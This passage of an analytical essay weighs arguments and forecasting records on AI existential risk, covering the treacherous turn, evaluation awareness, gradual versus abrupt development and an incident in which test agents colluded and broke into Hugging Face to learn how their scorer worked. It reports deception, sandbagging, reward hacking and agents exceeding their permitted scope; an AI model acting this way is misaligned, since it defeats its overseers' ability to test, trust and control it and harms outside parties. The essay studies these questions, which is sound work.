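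Kokotajlo also thinks talking about falsifiability helps people decide whom to trust, because fortune-tellers and pundits avoid saying anything that could separate them from their rivals. He thinks MIRI does better on this than the average intellectual, but worse than some others who write about AI risk.

### A hostile system that behaves well

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with hostile goals behaves well while it is weak, to avoid correction, and acts on its goals once people can no longer stop it. Good behaviour from a weak AI is therefore little evidence against this hypothesis, a problem that everyone in the dispute has to deal with.

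Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compared this with a move in the philosophy of religion. Many philosophers argue that a good and all-powerful God would not permit pointless suffering, such as that of a deer that burns unseen in a forest fire. They infer that because this suffering seems to serve no greater good, it probably serves none. Sceptical theists reject the inference because they think human minds are too limited to conclude that God has no reason just because we can't see one.

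The argument about AI is similar. Critics propose keeping an AI in a simulated environment and testing it until everyone is satisfied that it is benevolent. Bostrom answers that a clever hostile system would try to seem benevolent. He adds that an AI might conceal its abilities, or even invite its own destruction because it expects engineers to build a similar one. Danaher notes that both arguments block an ordinary inference from how things seem to how they are, and that the gap between a limited human mind and a superior one makes this plausible. He wonders whether any amount of testing would satisfy Bostrom.

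Danaher is sympathetic and says that legitimate worries about AI can survive his criticism. But in a summary for IEET, a technology think tank, he argues that accepting the treacherous turn significantly limits what people can claim to know, as accepting sceptical theism does for believers.

How much a system's good behaviour should reassure anyone depends on how often a hostile system would behave badly. Suppose a hostile system behaves well on 95 per cent of occasions and a harmless system on 99 per cent. Each good observation then multiplies the odds of hostility by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. Ten independent good observations multiply the odds by about 0.66, which lowers a 10 per cent probability of hostility to about 7 per cent. A single bad observation multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.01, or 5, and about 39 good observations would be needed to offset it.

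A hundred independent good observations would multiply the odds by 0.016, which is strong evidence. Barnett and colleagues can point to millions of conversations, which would have settled the question long ago if the numbers above were right. The defender therefore has to claim that the observations are not independent, because a hostile system has the same reason to behave well in every conversation where it cannot win. In the limiting case, it behaves well exactly as often as a harmless system, and no number of conversations favours either theory.

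Other observations distinguish hostile systems from non-hostile ones much better. Testers could give a system what looks like a real opportunity to escape control, with no sign that anyone is watching. The last column of the table uses made-up probabilities to show the factor by which ten good results multiply the odds that a system is hostile.

| Observation | Good behaviour if hostile | Good behaviour if not | Factor after ten good results |
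|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation, hostile system sometimes slips | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Ordinary conversation, hostile system never slips | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Apparent chance to escape, system believes it | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.001 |
| Same test, but system sees through nine out of ten | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

Ten convincing tests provide more evidence than a hundred ordinary conversations, but they lose nearly all of that value if the system usually recognises them as tests. This problem was speculative in 2015, but some models can now tell tests from real use, so testers have to measure whether a model believed a test was real before they can interpret a good result. Testers can also train some models to hide a hostile goal, then check whether colleagues who don't know which models these are can identify them. If a detection method succeeds in such trials, its results would be evidence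 even about a system that never reveals a hostile goal in its behaviour.

Researchers can therefore avoid the comparison with theology, because they can examine and experiment on the systems they study. They can read every parameter of a network, although they understand few of them, and can deliberately make as many deceptive copies as they like. Philosophers of religion can't inspect God's reasons or create a second deity as a control.

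Barnett and colleagues compare the hypothesis to suspecting that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, which they say is implausible without specific evidence. They are right about the coworker because we know how rarely people poison each other at work. We have no similar record for superhuman AI systems, so the starting probability has to come from a theory of training. Yudkowsky and Soares write that most possible goals behind friendly role-play lead to disaster, but this is a count of goals, and inferring a probability from it is as doubtful as it was in Arvan's argument.

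Their own theory, however, doesn't require today's models to have a secret plan. They suggest that ChatGPT may be pursuing something like a particular kind of user satisfaction, which usually coincides with helping. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* also warns against inferring motives from behaviour, because a system that acts nice 95 per cent of the time is not necessarily 95 per cent nice. A model with such drives would misbehave openly whenever they conflicted with its users' interests, so this version of the theory is much easier to test than the treacherous turn.

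### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares think that establishing what drives today's models might not help, because of what they call the gap between before and after. Before the gap, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, while after it, the AI would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their methods only before the gap, but the methods have to work after it, on the first try.

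Yudkowsky and Soares add that lessons from language models may not transfer to superintelligence, because AIs might modify themselves in ways that make those lessons obsolete, or a new kind of algorithm might replace language models. But if language models are a poor guide to superintelligence, so is their misbehaviour in the six incidents. They can consistently use the incidents to argue that developers don't yet have reliable control over current systems, but not to show what a very different system would want.

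Barnett and colleagues see a long continuum, rather than a sharp gap, between powerless agents and agents that could take over the world. Microsoft is somewhere in the middle, since it is hard to shut down but could not wipe out humanity. They argue that AIs will pass through this range and that developers will see and correct problems along the way, as engineers did with cars and aeroplanes. They point out that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, observed what went wrong and fixed it.

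Yudkowsky and Soares compare slow AI progress to enslaving young dragons that will roast their owners once mature, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer.

Capability can rise smoothly while behaviour changes abruptly, so gradual development doesn't by itself ensure that tests of one version will predict the behaviour of the next. A system might resist its developers only if it judged its chance of success to be above 50 per cent. Its actual chance might rise by a few percentage points with each version, but testers would see only obedience until the system judged that its chance had passed 50 per cent.

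But this requires the system to judge its chances accurately. Suppose the errors in its estimates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If its real chance of success is 10 per cent, it will overestimate badly enough to try on about 3 occasions in 100,000, rising to about 2,300 in 100,000 if its real chance is 30 per cent. These attempts would mostly fail, and people would see them. The gradual view therefore predicts that, if AIs have such goals, a period of clumsy and mostly unsuccessful resistance should come before any successful attempt. Evidence from that period could count against either side. If capable agents get many real opportunities during it and none tries, that counts against hidden hostility.

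The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but copies of one model may all make the same mistake or all avoid it. A system could also gain ability so quickly that the intermediate period lasts only weeks. Much of the dispute about the gap is over how long that period will be and whether developers will use it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Something resembling an intermediate case occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for their ability to carry out cyberattacks broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

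The year before, Yudkowsky and Soares had written that strange, high-pressure situations would expose drives that only partly match what developers want, and had cited models that cheat on programming tests. On the other side of the debate, Barnett and colleagues had written that same year that the most plausible future risks are those with precedents in existing systems, such as reward hacking. They also expected AIs that could resist control in some circumstances but not others. Agents that attack an outside company to learn how they will be graded fit both accounts, and their behaviour also resembles that of a human student who breaks into an examiner's office.

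So the attack does little to decide between them. Neither side gave a probability beforehand, so any likelihood ratio is a guess. If the attack was 1.5 times as likely under the alien-drives theory, it would take about seven such independent events to move someone from 20 per cent to 80 per cent, the gap between Barnett and MIRI in 2024. The 700 agents don't count as 700 events, because they communicated with each other and presumably shared much of their training.

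The attack is much stronger evidence against a third view, that developers can already rely on their agents to stay within their permitted scope. It also shows that agents can cooperate without authorisation, which matters for any safety plan that uses one AI to watch another.

In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport blames the experiment. He writes that millions of software developers use similar agents every day with little trouble, but that OpenAI added dangerous features, removed restrictions and released a large number of agents with poor containment. He compares this to putting experimental self-driving cars on a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest.

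If Newport is right, the conditions for the attack are rare in ordinary use, and the incident is a poor guide to how often agents misbehave. But by his account, OpenAI created those conditions to pass a hacking test quickly, not to provoke misbehaviour in an experiment, and other developers have similar reasons to run similar tests. His explanation also leaves open why agents with fewer restrictions carried out this attack in particular.

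The two theories differ more clearly about what should happen after developers respond. Barnett and colleagues' account implies that corrections will generalise, so such incidents will become rarer even as agents become more capable. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a correction will mostly remove the behaviour that developers noticed, and related behaviour will appear in situations they did not check.

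A developer could test this by dividing its tests into two groups, training only on the first, and measuring the rate of unauthorised actions in both. If the rate falls from 20 per cent to 1 per cent in the first group and to 2 per cent in the second, the correction has generalised, but not if the rate in the second group falls only to 18 per cent. The second group would have to differ substantially from the first, since otherwise both theories predict an improvement.

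*OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself* goes further, proposing that OpenAI publicly stake its reputation on a falsifiable claim about its ability to control its AI. The claim should be one where failure would be impossible to deny and success would be real evidence that extreme measures are unnecessary. The post doesn't specify a claim that would meet those conditions. It calls the idea extremely unrealistic, mainly because an AI company has nothing to gain from it.

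## How forecasts of AI have scored

Neither Yudkowsky and Soares nor their critics gave probabilities beforehand for an event like the attack on Hugging Face, so nobody can score them on it. Other people have published numerical forecasts about AI, and the outcomes of some are now known.

### Scoring a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

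- Someone says 80 per cent and the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- Someone says 80 per cent and it doesn't happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

A forecaster who always answers 50 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.25, and lower scores are better. The score rewards honesty, because a forecaster who believes the probability is q but states p expects a score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest when p equals q.

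Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Suppose it rains on 50 of 100 days. One forecaster says 50 per cent every day. Another says 90 per cent on 50 days, 45 of which are wet, and 10 per cent on the other 50, five of which are wet. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their probabilities can be taken at face value. But the second has a better Brier score (0.09 against 0.25, where lower is better), because that score also measures how well a forecaster tells wet days from dry ones.

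Much of the evidence below concerns superforecasters, people who consistently scored well in forecasting tournaments on world events. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that they had a Brier score of 0.081 on one set of questions, against 0.101 for the language model GPT-4.5 (lower is better). Brier scores are comparable only on similar questions, since anyone can score well on easy ones.

### How technology forecasts have done

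In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 a panel judged the list for Richard Albright and found that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time, although about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications had. In 2013 Shannon Fye and colleagues examined a larger collection of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones, and quantitative methods more accurate than qualitative ones. Experts predicted whether something would happen more accurately than they predicted when it would happen.

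These studies are less informative than they look, because most of the old forecasts were vague and had no probabilities, so the judges had to decide what each one meant. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the literature for Open Philanthropy in 2019, concluded that we can learn little from it about how well people can forecast over decades.

Tournaments give cleaner evidence, but mostly about forecasts made months ahead. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters could separate events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Philip Tetlock and colleagues later found that experts beat simple base rates on some kinds of question when forecasting 25 years ahead, though they were much less accurate than when forecasting two years ahead.

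J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond avoided the vagueness by testing a formula instead of people's forecasts. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), they collected cost records for 53 technologies. For each past date, they calculated the average yearly change in cost over the preceding five years, extended that trend forward, and compared the result with the technology's later cost.

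Their model assumes that the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant plus a random shock with standard deviation K. A forecast τ years ahead, made from m years of data, then has an expected squared error of

K²(τ + τ²/m).

The first term is the accumulated effect of future shocks. The second arises because the forecaster estimates the trend from only m years of data, and any error in that estimate grows with each year of extrapolation. With K = 0.1 and five years of data, a typical forecast is off by a factor of about 1.1 after one year, 1.7 after ten and 2.7 after twenty. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for shocks that partly carry over from one year to the next, the model matched the growth of errors in the historical tests fairly well.

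Farmer and Lafond's method gives a forecaster an error bar as well as a forecast. It also shows how much less accurate a forecast is when it relies on a short window, as people do when they extend the steep recent part of METR's time-horizon trend. A forecast five years ahead has about twice the expected squared error if it uses two years of data instead of seven. But Farmer and Lafond included only technologies that had clearly been improving, so their results don't cover technologies that never began to improve.

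### The existential-risk tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate. Some questions were about the next few years and some were about 2100. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the participants did on the first 38 questions to resolve.

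Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to what happened. The first three rows are tests for language models, and the last is a contest for school students.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
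| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The four results all depended on how fast language models improved, so someone who was wrong about that would be wrong four times. Multiplying the ratios favours the experts' picture of AI by about 65 to 1, but only if the results are treated as independent. The real ratio may be little higher than the ratio for a single question.

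The experts' advantage disappeared over the full set of questions, on which they and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate. This was partly because the experts expected fast progress in every field, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on energy. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

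Individual forecasters beat a sample of the educated public by a wide margin, but they didn't beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat trend extrapolation.

The tournament's organisers had hoped that near-term accuracy would show whose long-term views to trust. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on this risk. This is unsurprising, because a question about test scores bears mainly on how fast AI is improving, while the long-run disagreement is largely about what very capable systems would do.

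### Looking for early questions that divide people

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up in the spring of 2023 that explored whether participants could find questions that separated the two views better than the organisers' had. It involved 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI. For eight weeks they read, argued online and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

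The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six members of the worried group lowered their forecasts, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

Both groups could summarise the other side's case well, so ignorance of it doesn't explain the gap. They also agreed that powerful AI is likely. The sceptics gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the worried group gave 88 per cent. They differed on how soon AI would far exceed people in everything, how often it would acquire goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.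 Their median forecasts for a wider range of bad outcomes over a thousand years were much closer, at 30 per cent for the sceptics and 40 per cent for the worried group.

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A yes would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations, while a no would reassure the worried group. Even so, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by 5 per cent.

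Rosenberg and colleagues also compared each crux with an oracle that tells someone whether the catastrophe will happen. At least half of each group had a crux that was at least 5 to 10 per cent as informative as the oracle. In their example, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent sees a 20 per cent chance of an event that would lower their estimate to 6.2 per cent. If the event doesn't happen, their estimate rises to 29.7 per cent. That is a respectable amount of information from one question, but the question may change only one group's estimates. The worried group's best cruxes were about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and displays of power-seeking.

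The study was small, and the organisers had picked people because they disagreed, so we can't infer from it how stubborn forecasters are in general. It is some evidence against there being an obvious early test that everyone has overlooked. Near-term economic effects, which people often argue about, made poor cruxes. One of the more informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Relying on trusted peers may be sensible if they would change their minds only in response to new evidence, but it doesn't identify that evidence.

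### Forecasts made since 2025

The institute started a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in June 2025. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation over the first three.

So far the panel has also underestimated AI progress. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14 per cent of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was five problems out of 15. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different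 ones, so the rise to five was smaller than it looks in percentages.

The same thing nearly happened in the spring of 2026. The panel's median expert and median superforecaster predicted that METR's time horizon at 80 per cent success would be 3.4 and 3.5 hours, respectively, at the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that Claude Mythos Preview was credited with 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

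Panel members now expect AI to matter more by 2040 than they did nine months earlier, and superforecasters raised their estimates more than experts did. Superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than experts on every question. Their median date for AI to reach 80 per cent success on eight-hour software tasks is 2028, compared with 2030 for experts. Both groups give an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, under a demanding definition. The median date, if this happens, is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

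In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored a wider set of forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies expected it slightly too soon. When company heads said six months, six to 18 months was about right. Todd, who argued in early 2025 that general AI might arrive by 2030, includes his own forecasts among those that were too slow.

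Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post based on conversations at the institute, reports two explanations for this run of misses. Some experts think one large error affected many correlated questions, and expect forecasters to do better later. Others suspect that the usual winning method, starting from a historical base rate and adjusting it slightly, works badly for AI, and that reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws works better.

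The record is too short to show whether forecasts of AI are consistently biased, and the direction of the errors was less clear in the past. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023), by Javier Prieto, cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions that found only weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias towards predicting faster progress than occurred. A forecaster who adjusts every estimate towards faster progress would be basing that correction on only the last four years.

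### A gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad

Most scored forecasts compare groups of people, but a few compare views of how AI develops. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects AI's abilities and economic effects to grow fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky expects sharper, less predictable jumps. In late 2021 they looked for a question on which they would give different odds.

Yudkowsky thought his theory rarely gave advance predictions. In a conversation from the same series, Richard Ngo suggested that a later version of GPT might hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky replied that it could do so by recombining arguments it had read, without being able to do science. Both seemed to recognise that this left few experiments on which they would bet in opposite directions.

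Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad for their forecasts. Students in the contest have nine hours over two days to solve six problems. In February 2022, Christiano set out the terms, which asked whether an AI built before the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 contest would be able to win gold in it, under conditions such as the normal time limits. Christiano put the probability below 8 per cent and Yudkowsky put it above 16 per cent. Christiano also gave a probability below 4 per cent that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which he defined as usually problem 6, but problem 3 for certain combinations of topics.

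In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems within the time limits, scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. The contest's graders marked DeepMind's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. The public challenge Yudkowsky had first been discussing also required developers to release the AI's code before the contest. Neither company did, but Yudkowsky had objected to that requirement at the time, and the forecasts being compared did not include it.

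Neither model solved problem 6. DeepMind's AlphaProof had solved the 2024 problem 6, but it took up to three days on some problems. By Christiano's rule, the hardest problem that year appears to have been problem 3, which AlphaProof failed to solve. So his second forecast, against an AI solving the hardest problem, held up.

If we treat the two limits for the gold medal, 8% for Christiano and 16% for Yudkowsky, as exact forecasts, their Brier scores are 0.85 and 0.71. Both are far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would score. Yudkowsky did better, but the likelihood ratio between their forecasts is only 2.

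Christiano had said beforehand that a win would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit, which doubles the odds in his favour. Christiano also said that it might raise his own probability of a very rapid takeoff to superintelligence from about 30 per cent to about 50. Doubling the odds on 30 per cent gives 46 per cent, so the two statements roughly agree. At that rate, moving someone from 10 per cent to 90 would take seven independent results in the same direction.

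Even one bit may overstate the evidence for the theory of jumps. Smooth economic growth does not imply a low probability of a gold medal in 2025. Christiano's forecast also depended on guesses about how hard the problems were and how much developers would spend on mathematics. Someone who shared his theory but expected heavy investment in reasoning could have said 30 per cent. A single resolved question tests a forecaster's theory and side assumptions together, which is Duhem's problem again, and separating them takes many questions.

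### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, makes far more checkable claims. It describes month by month how AI systems take over AI research and, in one of its two endings, kill nearly everyone. In early 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland graded its claims about 2025. They found that most qualitative predictions were on schedule, but measurable quantities had moved at very roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

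In the scenario, AI can do the work of the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after the scenario's publication. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, this would take about 35 months, so the date would slip to early 2028. Kokotajlo and Lifland later revised the pace upward. Their group's most recent forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), says that its expected dates have become slightly earlier and that the model and evidence behind them have improved.

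They deserve credit for publishing a detailed scenario and then grading it. But they chose which quantities to count and how to combine them, and a different grader might get a different percentage. The scenario was also faster than most of its authors' median forecasts, so progress slower than the scenario doesn't necessarily mean those forecasts were wrong.

The grade covers only the scenario's first year, which mostly continues existing trends in test scores, revenue and computing power. A critic who expects AI to remain an ordinary technology could have forecast much the same. The scenario's alarming claims are about later years, when automated research speeds itself up and the systems acquire goals of their own. A score of 100 per cent for 2025 would have been good evidence that the authors judge trends well, but weak evidence about whether AI systems will acquire such goals.

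### Questions that resolve too late

A forecast about 2100 can't be scored until then, and no forecaster would survive to be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction. Researchers have tried two ways around these problems.

Conditional trees are a way to find early indicators of distant outcomes. An interviewer starts with a distant question, such as whether AI will cause extinction by 2100, and asks an expert which event in the next few years would most change their answer. The expert estimates how likely the event is, and how likely they would consider extinction if it did or didn't happen. Each outcome becomes a branch, and the expert names the next informative event along it.

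Tegan McCaslin and colleagues at the institute tested the method in 2024. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, who produced 75 questions, and then had forecasters estimate how much the answers would change their views on extinction. By these estimates, the questions resolving by 2030 were on average about nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. The interviews therefore produced better questions than the websites did, but only if the forecasters correctly predicted their own reactions. People may not change their minds as they expect to, and if their theory of the risk is wrong, they will be watching for the wrong signs.

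METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) took a similar approach to a nearer-term question. It asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how much AI progress would speed up, and how that would affect society, if measurements of AI's research ability gave particular results. This makes the measurements more useful because people have committed to an interpretation before seeing the results.

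A conditional forecast can link two events without implying that one causes the other. Someone might think catastrophe more likely if governments pass strict AI laws, because only frightening incidents would lead to such laws, without thinking the laws would cause the catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten describes an attempt by the institute to study the difference between conditional and causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game. Unlike history, a saved game can be reloaded, so experimenters can change one thing and see what follows.

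The institute hopes that AI systems will eventually answer such questions in bulk. They are now very good at ordinary questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that, by July 2026, the institute no longer found a statistically significant difference between AI systems and skilled people on its benchmark. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found professional forecasters ahead of the ten best bots by a margin that could easily be chance. But AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions in an earlier test by the institute, and they have underestimated AI progress much as people have.

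In 2021, Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed reciprocal scoring, a way to score forecasts when the true answer is unavailable. Each forecaster is scored on how well they predict the median answer of another group of skilled forecasters, whose members are trying to predict the first group's median. If both groups believe that the other is careful and well informed, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the truth.

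Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions that did resolve. Forecasters rewarded this way were about as accurate as those rewarded for being right. The researchers then asked separate groups of superforecasters how many lives various measures against COVID-19 would save. Nobody can observe that number, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. The groups gave similar answers.

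The objection is that two groups with the same blind spot will agree with each other even when both are wrong. For example, a forecaster in 2022 might have privately thought that an AI had a 50 per cent chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal by July 2025. If the forecaster's target was the superforecasters' 2.3 per cent, reporting that belief would have lowered their score.

| Answer given | Squared error against the group's 2.3% | Brier score against what happened |
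|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 2.3% (matching the group) | 0 | 0.95 |

Reciprocal scoring would have rewarded this person for hiding the better forecast. Its successful test on ordinary questions doesn't remove this worry, because skilled groups have no large shared error on those questions but have had one on AI for several years. The panel's question about general AI has a milder form of the problem. It resolves when most panel members agree that such a system exists, so a forecaster has to predict their opinion as well as the technology.

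### Whether extinction probabilities should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in July 2024 that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They consider three ways to estimate such a probability. Insurers use past frequencies, but there are no similar past events from which to estimate the risk of extinction from AI. Astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason for a government to give it special authority when forecasters disagree by a factor of ten or more.

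They add that nobody can measure skill at forecasting rare disasters. Suppose one person gives each of 100 independent disasters a 1 per cent chance, another gives each a 0.01 per cent chance, and none of them happens. The first person's estimates imply a 37 per cent chance of that outcome, and the second's imply 99 per cent. The 100 results therefore favour the second person by less than 3 to 1, although their estimates differ by a factor of 100. Forecasts of extinction can't be tested even this way, because there is no such series of trials.

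The answers also depend on how the question is asked. In a survey connected with the tournament, the public's median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was about 5 per cent when people answered in percentages. It was about one in 15 million when they answered in odds and were shown examples of unlikely events.

The blogger Scott Alexander has defended such probabilities, arguing that they can carry information without a formal model behind them because some people are reliably better than others at estimating the chances of one-off events. That is true of elections and wars. But in the tournament, accuracy on short-run questions was unrelated to views on long-run risk, so a good record on elections is not much of a qualification for forecasting that risk.

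A stronger reply is that governments can't avoid judging the risk by refusing to state a view. A government that does nothing about AI acts as if the risk is too small to be worth reducing. An unreliable estimate is as poor a basis for inaction as for a ban, whether the estimate is 0.12 per cent or 20 per cent.

Some of the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study denied that the gap matters for policy. One called a 1 per cent risk high. Another thought that a 1 per cent chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same response as a 25 per cent chance. If the risk is 0.12 per cent, the sceptics' median, a measure that removed a tenth of it would save nearly a million lives in expectation. But Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of calculation, because the stakes are so large that almost any estimate of the risk, however poorly founded, would justify almost any measure.

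They recommend choosing policies that would help across the whole range of estimates, including those close to zero. That seems right for measures with small downsides, such as reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. It doesn't settle whether to halt frontier development, because a halt could be well justified if the risk is 20 per cent and a mistake if it is 170 times lower. Supporters and opponents of a halt have to argue about how training shapes a system's goals, since we can't yet use forecasters' track records to decide between those two numbers.
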